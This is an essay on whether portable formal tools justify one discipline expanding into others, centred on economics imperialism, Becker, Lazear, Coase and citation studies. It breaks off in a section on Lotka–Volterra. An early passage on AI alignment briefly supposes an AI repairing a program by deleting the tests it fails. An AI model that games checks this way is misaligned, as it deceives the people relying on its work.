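# Whether portable formal tools justify one discipline's expansion into others

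## What it means for one discipline to expand into another

Economics imperialism is the persistent use of economic theory to explain phenomena that researchers in another discipline already consider theirs to explain. Since the 1950s economists have applied their models of choice and markets to racial discrimination, voting, crime, law, marriage and religion, all of which already had their own specialists. Much of economic theory consists of formal tools, meaning mathematical structures and theorems about them, which researchers can apply to more than one subject. Many of the economists involved are proud of the label. Gary Becker, who probably did more of this work than anyone, said in the Acton Institute interview *Economic Imperialism*, "I am an economic imperialist."

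Any discipline with portable mathematics faces the question of whether such an expansion is justified. Mathematicians, economists and theoretical computer scientists have raised it again by bringing formal methods to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. For example, a firm that asks an AI system to repair a program does not want it to delete the tests that the program fails. Economists have been expanding into other disciplines for far longer, so their record is the better place to start.

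### Children as durable goods

Demographers in the 1950s had trouble forecasting births. They had mostly extended past trends, but births fell sharply in the 1930s and rose sharply after the war. Becker (1960), in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, offered them a theory that economists had developed to explain demand for cars, houses and refrigerators.

Becker argued that children are a consumption good because they give their parents satisfaction, and a durable one because they cost money and give satisfaction over many years. Where children earn wages or work on the farm, they are also a production good. Parents choose how many to have and how much to spend on each. Becker called spending per child "quality" and compared expensive children to Cadillacs and cheaper ones to Chevrolets, but added that he meant nothing moral by it. He conceded that the classification might seem "strained,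 artificial, and perhaps even immoral".

In return, Becker could make predictions. When families grow richer, they buy somewhat more cars and much better ones. In the estimates Becker cited, a 1 percent rise in income went with about 2 percent more spending on cars but only 0.31 percent more cars. By analogy, richer parents should have slightly more children and spend a great deal more on each. The prediction about spending was plainly right, but the one about the number of children looked wrong, since in most data richer families had fewer. Becker answered that poorer couples knew less about contraception and so had more children than they wanted.

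Becker checked this using 1941 data from a survey of Indianapolis couples. Over the whole sample, the poorest group had 2.3 children per couple and one of the richer groups had 1.5. Among couples who had planned every birth, however, the richest averaged more than twice as many children as the poorest. Other figures from the survey supported him less. The number of children that fertile couples said they wanted still fell slightly as income rose, and Becker had to rely on another researcher's correction to make the relationship positive. In a comment published with Becker's paper, James Duesenberry of Harvard wrote that the evidence "did not strike me as exactly overwhelming".

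Economists still liked the approach, and Doepke (2014) explains why in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children*. Becker held tastes fixed and looked for the explanation of the falling birth rate in incomes and prices, which researchers can measure. Many observers had instead concluded that people had lost some of their taste for children, but one can explain almost anything by saying that tastes changed.

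The mathematics also turned out to contain more than he had used. Suppose parents have *n* children, spend *q* on each, and buy an amount *y* of everything else at price *π*. Their budget is

*nq* + *πy* = income.

One more child costs *q*, and one more unit of quality costs *n* because the parents pay for it once per child. So when richer parents spend more on each child, they raise the price of having another. Becker had put a version of this budget in a footnote in 1960. In 1973, as Doepke recounts, he and H. Gregg Lewis concluded that the number of children can fall as income rises, even if parents would want more of both quantity and quality at fixed prices. The budget alone now explained the puzzling fact, so Becker no longer needed the explanation based on contraception.

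Some took offence on moral grounds. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled similar hostility to the phrase "human capital", which critics found demeaning because it seemed to treat people as machines. He hesitated for a long time before using the phrase as a book title, and then added a long subtitle as a hedge. In the lecture, he still called his analysis of the family "quite controversial".

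Other critics did not object to the Cadillac comparison but thought the theory was missing something. Duesenberry used to tell his students that economics is about how people choose and that sociology is "all about why they don't have any choices to make". He said nobody in the room felt free to choose between two children who go to university and four who stop after high school. Bernard Okun of Princeton made a related point. Parents in a Park Avenue penthouse cannot house their child in the slums of the Lower East Side, so when they raise their own standard of living they also raise the child's, whether or not they decided to buy "quality". Both men used economics themselves, so the dispute was not simply between economists and everyone else.

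### Six terms

The fertility example supplies most of what a reader needs in order to follow the wider argument.

- A *model* is a simplified description of a situation, usually mathematical, from which one can work out consequences. Becker's household, which divides its income between children and everything else, is a model.
- An *assumption* is something the modeller takes as given and does not derive. Becker began by assuming that every family has perfect control over the number and spacing of its births.
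- A *theorem* is a statement that someone has proved from stated assumptions. If a household spends all its income, and its income rises while prices stay put, then it must spend more on at least one thing. The proof guarantees this wherever the assumptions hold, and it gives no help in finding out where they hold.
- *Utility* is a number that a model attaches to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. If a couple would rather have two children and a small car than one child and a large car, the first combination has the higher utility.
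- An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody has reason to act differently, given what everyone else is doing. A rent at which landlords offer exactly as many flats as tenants want is one.
- A situation has *Pareto efficiency* when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Two children who each prefer the other's sandwich have not reached it until they swap. Fairness is a separate matter: if one child has both sandwiches and wants to keep them, that is Pareto efficient too.

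### Expansion with and without a prior occupant

The definition of economics imperialism given at the start comes from the philosopher Uskali Mäki's *Economics Imperialism* (2008). Most of the literature uses the term "economic imperialism", but Mäki added the *s* because the usual term also means the domination of poor countries by rich ones.

Mäki starts from a broader notion, economics expansionism, which is the persistent attempt to apply an economic theory to new types of phenomena and so explain more with the same premises. Imperialism is the special case in which the new phenomena lie in another discipline's territory. He defines a discipline's territory as whatever its researchers have conventionally seen as their task to explain, even if they have explained it poorly or never tried.

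Expansion can therefore happen without imperialism. Mäki's example, taken from the economist Gordon Tullock, is the economics of charity and non-profit organizations, a new field that economists set up without displacing anyone. Becker's Nobel committee allowed for both kinds of expansion when it credited him with explaining behaviour that other social sciences had previously dealt with, "if at all".

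Whether an expansion counts as imperialist can depend on the topic's history, as fertility shows. Malthus, an economist, had a theory of population long before there were departments of sociology. His prediction that births would rise with income failed once countries industrialized, and as Becker tells it, the failure persuaded economists that family size lay outside their subject. By 1960 demographers, sociologists and psychologists had taken up the topic. Becker's paper was therefore imperialist on Mäki's definition, although economists had been there first. If the other disciplines had never taken up the topic, the same paper would have been mere expansion. Mäki accepts this and regards the difference as a practical one, which mainly affects how likely somebody is to object.

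Edward Lazear (1999), in *Economic Imperialism*, uses a different definition. He counts any extension of economics beyond classical topics such as consumer choice, the theory of the firm and explicit markets. By that standard, an economist who studies personnel policy inside a firm is an imperialist, regardless of who studied it before. Lazear's definition is suited to measuring how far economics has spread, but Mäki's is better for judging a dispute because it applies only when another party has something to lose.

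Mäki also distinguishes three things that an expanding discipline can extend. Imperialism of scope concerns which phenomena its theories explain. Imperialism of style concerns which techniques and standards of inquiry researchers accept. Imperialism of standing concerns prestige and academic power. These often occur together, but one can occur without the others. If a sociology journal began to demand formal proofs for purely sociological theories, that would be a change of style without a change of scope. If a ministry stopped consulting sociologists about schools and called in economists, the economists would gain standing before they had explained anything about schools. A sociologist who resents that gain may have no objection to the economists' theory, so defending the theory would not address the resentment.

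Mäki means these distinctions to apply to economics and equally to evolutionary theory, neuroscience or any other field that extends its explanations into another discipline. He finds it curious that people so rarely use the word "imperialism" for the other fields.

### Marshall's definition and Robbins's

How far economists feel entitled to expand into other disciplines depends partly on how they define economics. Mäki compares two famous definitions. Alfred Marshall called economics "a study of mankind in the ordinary business of life", specifically the part most closely connected with getting and using the material requisites of wellbeing. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1935 that it studies human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses".

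Marshall defines economics by its subject matter, which includes what a family pays for shoes and school fees. Whether the couple wants a third child, stays married, or goes to church is outside that subject matter or at best on its edge, so an economist who wrote about these questions would be moving away from economics.

Robbins's definition picks out an aspect that almost any behaviour can have. The couple's income and hours are limited and have other uses, so the third child is as much an economic matter as the shoes. The definition also puts no limit on what the ends may be. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist whom Mäki quotes, listed reputation, adventure, sex, status, eternal salvation and a good night's sleep among them. Becker likewise assumed that people maximize welfare "as they conceive it", whether they are selfish, loyal or spiteful. He named time as the most fundamental constraint,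 since economic growth multiplies goods but the day stays at twenty-four hours. If every activity takes time that could be spent on something else, Robbins's condition holds for every activity.

This is why Robbins's definition allowed economists to expand into other disciplines, while Marshall's hardly did. Still, it would be wrong to say the definition caused the expansion. Mäki notes that decades passed before economists made much use of the freedom it gave them. James Buchanan, who applied economics to politics, rejected Robbins's definition and preferred to define economics by exchange. Robbins's definition is also narrower than Marshall's in some respects, because strictly applied it excludes innovation, entrepreneurship and purely aggregate relationships, which few economists would want to give up.

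A subject can also fall under Robbins's definition without scarcity explaining much about it. Parents face scarcity, but it does not follow that scarcity accounts for much of the difference between one family's size and another's. Duesenberry could accept the definition in full and still hold that convention leaves most couples very little to decide.

### Three questions in one dispute

Debates about economics imperialism tend to combine three questions: why economics spread, whether its explanations are true, and whether it was entitled to displace other disciplines.

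Why economics spread is a question for historians and sociologists of science. Lazear credits the discipline's rigor and generality. Ronald Coase, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought it more plausible that economists were "looking for fields in which they can have some success" (quoted in Mäki). For fertility, another possible explanation is that demographers' forecasts had just failed in public. Any of these explanations could be correct whether Becker's theory is true or false.

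The explanations have to be tested against evidence about families, and that evidence is mixed. Doepke, an admirer and former student of Becker's, says the trade-off between the quantity and quality of children has been the dominant theoretical framework in the economics of fertility for fifty years. But he also reports that studies of twin births in Norway and Israel, which served as natural experiments in family size, found little or no effect on children's education. Similar studies in developing countries did find the trade-off. Doepke reasonably suggests that in rich countries, free schooling and limits on child labour make an extra child less likely to reduce the others' education. The theory's reach therefore depends on institutions that the original model did not include. *The propensity to have children in Hungary* finds that the basic model cannot adequately explain today's very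 low birth rates, and changes some of its starting assumptions to fix this. In the theory's favour, *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that evolutionary ecologists arrived at the same trade-off independently.

A true explanation does not by itself entitle one discipline to expand into another, because it may answer only some of the questions that the earlier specialists were asking. Becker's 1960 paper let religion, race and age influence a family's tastes but took those tastes as given, so it left others to explain why a religious community wants large families. Later versions also rely on assumptions they do not explain. *An Ongoing Gender Revolution in Europe* describes a standard model in which a woman's higher earnings may reduce births because children take up time she could spend in paid work, a prediction that assumes she is the main carer.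 Sociologists have challenged that assumption and studied how norms of care differ between societies. If economists had replaced them, it is not clear who would have done that work.

Lazear judges success by whether others adopt the economic approach or lose ground to economists. This is a good measure of how far economics has spread. Using it to answer the other two questions would also require showing that scholars adopt theories because the theories are true, and that little of value disappears when those who lose ground leave. Mäki accepts that explaining more with less is a scientific virtue, but proposes three constraints on pursuing it.

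## Lazear's case from rigor, generality and adoption

Lazear believes that economists earned their expansion. By "almost any market test", Lazear writes, economics is the premier social science, since it attracts the most students and holds the attention of policy makers and journalists. He dismisses luck and "the inherent charm of economists" as explanations. His argument, which became a journal article in 2000, comes down to five statements:

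1. Economists have a rigorous language, which lets them put complicated ideas in simple, abstract terms.
2. That language rests on three ideas: maximization, equilibrium and efficiency.
3. The three ideas apply to almost any social question, including many that involve no money and no explicit market.
4. Scholars in other disciplines have adopted these ideas, or have lost ground to economists who use them.
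5. The expansion has therefore succeeded, and it succeeded because of the tools.

By Lazear's own test, the fourth statement is enough to show that the expansion succeeded, but not that the tools caused its success.

### Three ideas at work

For Lazear, a rigorous economist states a theory that evidence could refute, tests it, and revises it in light of the results. He says that much of the rigor in economics depends on mathematics, but he does not treat the two as the same. Such a theory has to leave out most of the world's detail. Lazear is not embarrassed to tell the old joke about a starving economist, stranded with a can of food, who assumes a can opener. He thinks economists succeed where other social scientists fail because they are willing to abstract.

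Maximization means that people and firms do as well as they can, by their own standards and within their limits. Lazear values the assumption because it yields predictions about situations that nobody has observed. A theorist can change a price or a rule in the model and work out how a maximizing person would respond. A theorist who instead says that people sometimes follow habit and sometimes obey a norm cannot predict what they will do without also specifying when they do each.

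Equilibrium lets economists turn predictions about individuals into predictions about groups. One of Lazear's best examples is Becker's doctoral work on racial discrimination. Becker supposed that some employers dislike hiring black workers, and he measured the dislike by *d*, the extra wage an employer would pay for an equally able white worker. Suppose unprejudiced employers offer half the jobs in a town, and employers whose *d* is $5 an hour offer the other half. If black workers make up a tenth of the workforce, they can all work for the unprejudiced employers, and no pay gap appears. If they make up 60 percent, some must work for the prejudiced employers, who will hire them only at $5 an hour less than white workers. The unprejudiced employers then have no reason to pay black workers more than this lower wage, so the gap opens for all black workers. Its size depends on the *d* of the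 most prejudiced employer whom black workers need, not on the average level of prejudice.

Becker's model also implies that discrimination should fade, because prejudiced employers pay more for the same work, earn less on their capital and eventually lose out to their rivals. Lazear concedes that pay gaps have nevertheless lasted a long time. He concludes that something else must explain them, perhaps prejudiced customers or what happens to people before they start work. This is the testing and revising he describes, but it leaves maximization alone, as he says such revisions almost always do. Economists go on assuming that people maximize something, "even if the something is unorthodox". Evidence can therefore refute a particular model but hardly ever the assumption of maximization. That is reasonable, since a bridge collapse is no reason to give up calculus. But it means that a successful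 model lends only weak support to maximization in general, because a failed one would not have counted against it.

Efficiency, the third idea, mostly serves to prompt further questions. If two people in a model fail to make a deal that would benefit both, the economist asks what stopped them. Lazear applies this to layoffs. Suppose a firm pays a worker a wage *W* of $60,000, her work is worth *Q* = $50,000 to the firm, and her best alternative elsewhere is worth *A* = $55,000 to her. The firm loses $10,000 a year by keeping her, and she gains $5,000 a year by staying. If she has a right to the job, any yearly payment between those two figures would leave both sides better off if she went. In general, a buyout can work when

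*W* − *A* < *W* − *Q*, which is the same as *A* > *Q*.

So a deal is possible exactly when she is worth more somewhere else. Lazear compares this rule with a human resources textbook, in which the right level of staff turnover "depends on the circumstances". The rule is clearly better, but a manager using it still has to find *Q* and *A*. Lazear admits that this may be difficult but replies that the older approach had the same difficulty.

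Lazear supports his claim of generality with a long list of topics, from religion and riots to etiquette. In his own work on language, people learn a language to trade with its speakers, so a minority has more reason to learn the majority's language than the reverse. Using the American censuses of 1900 and 1990, he found that immigrants who lived among many people from their homeland were much less likely to speak fluent English. He calls the findings "extremely strong". The correlation may well be strong, but few theories of language learning would predict the opposite, so it gives little reason to prefer his.

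### The full price of an evening

The allocation of time shows the method at its neatest. One might think that rich and poor people spend their evenings differently because they like different things. Becker assumed instead that households make their own enjoyment out of bought goods and time. In symbols, an enjoyment *z* comes from goods *x* and time *t* through a production function *f*:

*z* = *f*(*x*, *t*).

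Time has a price too, namely what the person could have earned by working. The full price of an activity is therefore

full price = money spent + (hourly wage × hours).

Lazear observes that high earners buy opera tickets while low earners play basketball and watch television. He gives no prices, but invented ones can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose basketball costs $5 and takes 4 hours, and opera costs $150 and takes 3 hours.

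| Hourly wage | Full price of basketball | Full price of opera | Opera ÷ basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 + $40 = $45 | $150 + $30 = $180 | 4.0 |
| $100 | $5 + $400 = $405 | $150 + $300 = $450 | 1.1 |

A night at the opera costs the low earner as much as four games of basketball, but costs the high earner barely more than one. For anyone earning more than $145 an hour, opera is cheaper. Two people with identical tastes but different wages would therefore have good reason to spend their evenings differently.

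As with fertility, Becker had moved the explanation from tastes to wages and prices. The theory also makes testable predictions. Someone who retires on a large pension stays rich but no longer gives up wages when she spends time on leisure. If the theory is right, she should turn to slower and less expensive pleasures. If people go to the opera because of their upbringing, retirement should make no such difference.

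The calculation shows that the pattern could arise without a difference in taste, but it doesn't rule one out. High earners can also afford more of everything, and many grew up with parents who took them to concerts. Either fact could produce the same pattern. Lazear says market data support the model's predictions, but he names no study at that point. The calculation also values every hour at the wage, which suits a self-employed lawyer better than a clerk whose employer sets her hours. If the clerk could not have worked on Saturday night, the evening costs her no earnings.

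### Broader thinkers and happy Californians

Lazear concedes that economists must simplify to be rigorous, and that simplifying narrows their view. He says sociologists, anthropologists and perhaps psychologists think more broadly, so they may be "better at identifying issues, but worse at providing answers". He regards this as a sensible division of labour.

Lazear's concession that economists are less good than other scholars at noticing important questions is in tension with his test of success. One way for economists to pass the test is to force other scholars "out of business" on a topic. If those scholars were the ones who noticed the important questions, economists would then have to notice them on their own.

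Psychologists have also embarrassed economists with experiments in which people do not behave as economic theory implies. Lazear welcomes economists who build such findings into models of maximizing individuals, as George Akerlof did. He has less patience with researchers who only show that the standard model does not fit the data. He sees a puzzle as a starting point and thinks scholars succeed by increasing understanding, "not by increased confusion".

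He illustrates the difference with a survey by two psychologists, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. People think of California as a pleasant place to live, yet Californians reported being no happier than other Americans. The psychologists found this odd, but Lazear says an economist would have expected it, because people can move. Someone in Chicago who would be happier in California has a reason to go there. As such people arrive, they push up the price of land until there is no more to gain by moving. A person who is undecided between the two places must then be equally happy in either.

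The answer is clever, but it applies to the undecided person, while the survey compared whole populations. If everyone has the same tastes, the two populations should be equally happy. If tastes differ, then on Lazear's account everyone except the undecided is happier where they already live. The average Californian could then be happier or unhappier than the average Chicagoan without contradicting his theory. So the survey's result fits his theory but was a weak test of it. His answer also assumes that people can predict how happy a move would make them, which a psychologist would want to test first.

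### Rigorous proofs and careless uses

Ben Fine, an economist at SOAS in London who rejects the mainstream approach, disputes the claim of rigor. Fine (2007), in *The Historical Logic of Economics Imperialism*, hypothesizes that economics is not mathematically rigorous, "let alone conceptually". He says economists draw on a narrow range of mathematics, mainly calculus and statistics. More seriously, he thinks they keep using maximizing individuals and production functions even where mathematical results count against this.

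One of Fine's examples is general equilibrium, a state in which supply matches demand in every market at once. By the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu had found conditions under which such a state exists. Economists would also like to know that there is only one and that the economy will move towards it, but the theory does not guarantee either in general. Fine says that economists respond by assuming the problem away.

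This matters for Lazear because he thinks the insistence on equilibrium sets economics apart from the other social sciences. If a model has several equilibria, one cannot use it to predict which will occur. Lazear knows this, and describes a model of riots in which people join in if they expect many others to, since the police can arrest only so many. The same neighbourhood can therefore be calm or rioting, depending on what people expect. In a footnote he adds that the story is incomplete without a theory of how those expectations form and change. Psychology and sociology would be obvious places to look for such a theory.

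Some of Fine's other arguments are weaker. For example, he appeals to Russell's paradox, a contradiction in the early foundations of set theory, to argue that nobody can build an adequate concept of the state or of institutions by adding up individuals. He reports a commentator's reply that neither bridges nor economic theories fall down because of the philosophical foundations of mathematics. The reply seems right, and Fine's case does not depend on the paradox.

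Fine mostly finds carelessness in the use of theorems, and he does not claim that the proofs are wrong. He thinks the carelessness grows as a theory spreads. Pioneers state its limitations and then press on, and their successors forget those limitations. He contrasts Arrow, who voiced many reservations, with Debreu, who held that a properly axiomatized theory has a mathematical form "completely separated from its economic content". That separation lets economists use the same mathematics on different topics. It also means that they have to argue each time that the assumptions fit the new topic, however rigorous their proofs are.

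### Where economists gained ground and where they did not

Lazear has plenty of evidence that others adopted the economic approach. He cites a count by William Landes and Richard Posner in which law journal citations to economists associated with law and economics rose from 283 in 1976–1980 to 2,227 in 1986–1990. Management professors had taught finance by describing and classifying banks and other institutions, but financial economists replaced them "almost to the person". Economists also play an important part in the annual meetings of demographers, where even scholars who reject the economic approach have to take it into account.

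Lazear also acknowledges slower progress in some fields. Psychologists still dominated the study of marketing when he wrote, although economic analyses filled five of the eighteen chapters in a recent handbook. Most researchers in organizational behaviour had not accepted the economists' view of the firm. Economists used the same tools in every field, so rigor and generality alone cannot explain why they took over finance but made so little headway in organizational behaviour, and something about the subjects must have mattered too.

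### A forecast of retreat

Two decades before Lazear's paper, Coase (1978) proposed an explanation of this kind in *Economics and Contiguous Disciplines* and based a forecast on it. He first presented his paper in 1975, at a conference on organizing economic knowledge, and meant it partly for librarians who needed to know what economists would be writing about. He too described disciplines as competitors and even wrote of their market share. But he added that different people are satisfied with different answers, which makes it hard to say who has succeeded.

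Coase suggested that a common technique, theory or subject might hold a group of scholars together as a discipline. In the short run, a technique can give one group such an advantage that it moves into another field or even dominates it. He expected the subject to matter most in the long run, because what scholars study largely determines which techniques and theories they use.

His first example of a technique was linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest mix of inputs that achieves a given result. Suppose that somebody needs at least 14,000 calories and 420 grams of protein a week, and that beans cost $2 a kilo and rice $1. A kilo of either supplies 3,500 calories, but beans supply 210 grams of protein and rice only 70. With *b* kilos of beans and *r* kilos of rice, the task is to make the cost 2*b* + *r* as small as possible while satisfying

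*b* + *r* ≥ 4 (calories) and 3*b* + *r* ≥ 6 (protein).

Adding the two conditions gives 4*b* + 2*r* ≥ 10, so no adequate diet can cost less than $5. One kilo of beans and three of rice cost exactly $5. Rice alone would cost $6 and beans alone $8.

An economist might solve this faster than a nutritionist. But the nutritionist knows whether 420 grams of protein is enough, what else the diet lacks and whether anyone would keep to it. She can also learn linear programming. Coase thought some scholars in other fields would find the technique easier than most economists do. He did not expect economists to take over nutrition or oil refining, however good they became at it.

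Coase was only slightly more hopeful about cost–benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the gains and losses from a decision. Economists have an obvious advantage there because they are applying their own theory of prices. But public bodies usually choose the problem, and economists in an unfamiliar field tend to rely on other people's data. Coase expected economists to play a useful but subordinate part.

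Becker and Posner claimed that economists had a general theory of human behaviour as well as a technique. In this theory, people rationally maximize their satisfactions. Coase replied that people in courts and legislatures pursue different purposes from people in markets, perhaps less consistently, and under very different institutions. Understanding those purposes and institutions takes specialized knowledge that people from another discipline are unlikely to acquire. He had a low opinion of utility theory even within economics. Saying that people maximize utility does not explain what they want or why. Its main implication is that people will usually buy more of something when the price falls, which anyone familiar with markets already knows.

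He thought the great advantage of economists was that they could measure things in money. The motives that matter most in business show up in prices and incomes, so economists can compare costs with benefits precisely and check their hypotheses against data. They lose most of this advantage when they turn to voting or marriage. That would explain the pattern in Lazear's examples rather well. His example of the most complete conquest was finance, where prices are everywhere, while relations between colleagues are much harder to price.

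Coase did credit economists with some useful habits. They are used to studying a system whose parts depend on one another, and they recognize economic forces in other subjects. An economist who thinks of punishment as the price of crime will assume that heavier punishments reduce crime and try only to find out by how much. But other scholars can learn such insights, and Coase saw lawyers and political scientists already doing so. Once they had, economists would face competitors who knew their subjects better.

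He therefore did not expect economists to "continue indefinitely their triumphal advance", in a passage that Utset (1995) quotes at length in *Back to School with Coase*. His forecast depended on scholars in the other disciplines competing by learning what was worth learning. He also made an exception for social systems that are, in the words of his 1977 abstract, "so intermeshed with the economic system" that economists have to study both together. Property law, for instance, determines what people can buy and sell and how much it costs them to make a deal. Families and schools affect how many people are available for each kind of work. Coase expected economists to keep studying law and the family in order to understand the economy. On this reasoning, Becker's work on fertility should last to the extent that it helps explain the supply of labour.

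Lazear calls the Coase theorem the most celebrated result in law and economics. The theorem is that if bargaining cost nothing, resources would go to the same uses whoever held the legal rights to them. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Swimming Against the Current*, Coase himself had little interest in the economic analysis of law and even less confidence in it. His followers' work still counts as a success by Lazear's market test.

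Manuel Utset, a legal scholar, thinks Coase underrated both technique and cooperation. Utset argues that methods of solving problems are much harder to pass on than facts, because the recipient has to understand when and how to use them. He compares a reader with a new textbook on quantum mechanics to the developing countries that acquired advanced aircraft during the Cold War without the skills to fly or repair them. If techniques are that hard to pass on, economists could keep their advantage for much longer than Coase expected. A specialist might also do better working with an economist than trying to replace one.

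Fine is blunter and calls Coase "entirely wrong" to believe that economists would limit their expansion out of respect for other disciplines' findings. Coase set no date, so nobody can refute him outright, but one can look at what happened in the following decades.

### What other disciplines cite

Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, measured how often journals in sixteen other disciplines cited economics between 1970 and 2015. For most disciplines, they started from a leading journal, such as the *American Sociological Review*, and added the journals it cited most. They then calculated the share of each discipline's citations that went to economics, giving more weight to the journals that the leading one cited heavily. To see which kinds of economics these journals cited, they trained a program to sort economics papers into theory, empirical work and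 econometrics (work on statistical methods). In a random sample of 100 papers, the program agreed with human readers about 80 percent of the time, and the readers agreed with each other 82 percent of the time.

The results support Lazear's claim that economics is very influential. Economics was the most cited social science in seven of the sixteen disciplines and roughly tied for first in two more. In operations research, which uses mathematics to find the best way to run complex operations, the share of citations going to economics had roughly doubled since the late 1990s, to about 13 percent. In public health, the share had risen from almost nothing to 2 percent.

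The evidence gives less support to Lazear's explanation of the influence. By 2015 nearly 70 percent of other social scientists' citations to economics went to empirical papers. The figure was 80 percent in sociology, and in political science it rose from around 40 percent in the 1990s to over 60 percent. Suppose an economist estimates the effect of a training scheme by comparing applicants who won a place by lottery with those who did not. A sociologist can use the result without assuming that people maximize anything. Angrist and colleagues think such research designs have made empirical economics more credible and more worth citing.

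Lazear could claim part of the credit, since he also praised economists for their statistics. But that credit would be for good testing, and sociologists can test their own theories with the same methods. However, the study classed most papers that combined a theoretical model with substantive estimates as empirical, so some theory may have reached other disciplines in papers counted as empirical.

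In the mathematical disciplines, by contrast, about half of recent citations to economics went to theory and about a quarter to econometrics. Computer scientists hardly cited economics before 1990, but about 1 percent of their citations went to it in the 2000s. Angrist and colleagues attribute the growth to theory, mostly game theory and mechanism design. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Mechanism design uses it to find rules, such as auction rules, that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Here researchers in another discipline did adopt a formal tool, much as Lazear describes.

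The timing of economics' expansion also supports Lazear's case. In finance, accounting and political science, the influence of economics was at or near its peak by the mid-1980s, when economists still cited theory more than empirical work. Lazear, writing in 1999, therefore had reason to credit theory with the expansion he knew best. Much of the later growth in economics' influence on psychology, public health and medicine began around 2000, and Angrist and colleagues think empirical work may have driven it.

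Forty years after Coase predicted a retreat, there was no sign of a general one. The influence of economics had fallen only in the business disciplines. Over 40 percent of citations in finance journals went to economics in the 1970s, but just under 30 percent did in recent decades, and in accounting the share fell to about half its peak. This could be the retreat he predicted, or it could equally be that the economists who took over finance now cite one another in finance journals. The decline is also harder to interpret because the study reclassified some finance and accounting journals as economics when they cited it heavily.

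The data cannot settle the question, because Coase made a forecast about economists and the study counted citations to their ideas. If computer scientists learned game theory and then did the work themselves, citations to economic theory would rise while economists lost their advantage. Coase's forecast depended on that kind of competitive response.

Citations also include criticism. Lazear mentions a review that found sociologists paid attention mostly to human capital theory and critiques of it. Angrist and colleagues answer that a critic who responds to a paper must think it worth responding to. That is a fair defence of using citations to measure influence, but citations still don't show whether the cited work is correct. Their study also leaves out history, the humanities, and books, which matter more to sociologists and political scientists than to economists.

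### Other reasons to adopt a theory

Governments have their own reasons to want economists. Lazear says that the idea of efficiency permits "clear, unambiguous policy statements" on issues over which other disciplines "can only wring their hands". One of his examples is the value of a life. Suppose a perfectly safe job pays $2,500,000 over a lifetime, and a job with a 1 in 100 chance of death pays $2,550,000. If workers accept the risk for the extra $50,000, one can estimate that they value a life at 100 times that amount, or $5 million. Analysts have used the method to judge whether medical procedures and military equipment are worth the cost, and courts have used it to set damages. But a court that must name a sum would need a number even if workers badly misjudged the risks of their jobs and the number was therefore wrong.

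Funding may have helped too. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, promoted game theory heavily after the Second World War. It employed Arrow to work out how to represent the Soviet Union's aims in a game-theoretic model of the Cold War. But Fine notes that economists made little use of game theory for some time afterwards, and he does not think such funding was decisive. He puts more weight on the rapid growth of American economics departments, which organized the profession around the same core principles, although he admits he lacks a complete explanation.

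Prestige is another possible reason to adopt economists' methods. Lazear reports that finance had become the premier field in business schools and that the schools were competing for young accountants who knew economics. He takes this demand as evidence of the impact of economics. But a graduate student who noticed it would have had a good reason to learn economists' methods without asking whether they were better than the old ones. Citations from other disciplines are less open to this suspicion. A doctor who cites an economist has little to gain from pleasing economists, and Angrist and colleagues point out that citations from outside economics are less likely to reflect career concerns and fashions within it.

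Adoption is evidence for a theory only to the extent that people would have been less likely to adopt it if it were false. Suppose a theory has a 50 percent chance of being true, and scholars would adopt it with probability 0.8 if it were. If jobs and grants would lead them to adopt it with probability 0.6 even if it were false, adoption raises the chance that it is true to only 57 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.4). If they would adopt a false theory with probability 0.1, adoption raises that chance to 89 percent (0.8 ÷ 0.9). The market test gives adoption the same weight in both cases.

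False theories are less likely to spread where adopters can see the results, lose something if they are wrong and have an alternative. An oil refinery that uses linear programming meets all three conditions. If its costs did not fall, the managers would notice and could go back to their old methods, so their continued use of the technique is good evidence that it works there. A law professor who adopts the view that judges promote efficiency risks much less. If she is mistaken, the legal system will carry on as before, and it may be many years before anyone can show her error.

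Even when people have money at stake, their use of a theory can be misleading evidence for it if that use changes what the theory describes. The Black–Scholes formula gives a price for an option, which is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Lazear counts it among the successes of economics that options now trade very close to the prices the formula gives. But he adds that people's belief in the formula forces prices to conform to it, "whether they did so before or not". Because traders lose money when they misprice options, their use of the formula is good evidence about the market in which they use it, but it is no evidence that the formula was true of the market before they adopted it.

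## What moves when a formal tool changes fields

If Debreu was right that a theory's mathematical form is separate from its content, one can say exactly what portability is. Carrying a formal tool into a new subject takes four steps:

1. *The uninterpreted mathematics.* The researcher takes over equations, and the theorems about them, in which the symbols stand for nothing in particular.
2. *The mapping.* She says what each symbol stands for in the new subject.
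3. *The reasons.* She gives grounds for thinking that the mathematical assumptions hold of those things.
4. *The test.* She compares the results with that subject's own evidence.

A formal tool is portable to the degree that its mathematics can stay the same while the mapping from the mathematics to the subject matter changes. Even a perfectly portable tool can be useless in a new field, because each time it moves someone has to supply a new mapping, reasons for accepting it and a test of it.

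### Fish, wages and a theorem

During the First World War fishing declined in the upper Adriatic, and predatory fish became more common. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to know why. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, lists the assumptions behind the equations now named after Volterra and Alfred Lotka. Left alone, prey *x* multiply in proportion to their number and predators *y* die off in proportion to theirs. The more predators there are, the more slowly the prey increase, and the more prey there are, the more slowly the predators decline. In symbols,

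d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *by*)*x* and d*y*/d*t* = (−*c* + *kx*)*y*.

Both populations rise and fall in cycles, and over a full cycle prey average *c*/*k* and predators *a*/*b*. Now suppose that boats catch a fraction *f* of each species per year. The prey's growth rate falls to *a* − *f* and the predators' death rate rises to *c* + *f*, so the averages become

prey = (*c* + *f*)/*k* and predators = (*a* − *f*)/*b*.

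Less fishing therefore means more predators and fewer prey, as in the Adriatic.

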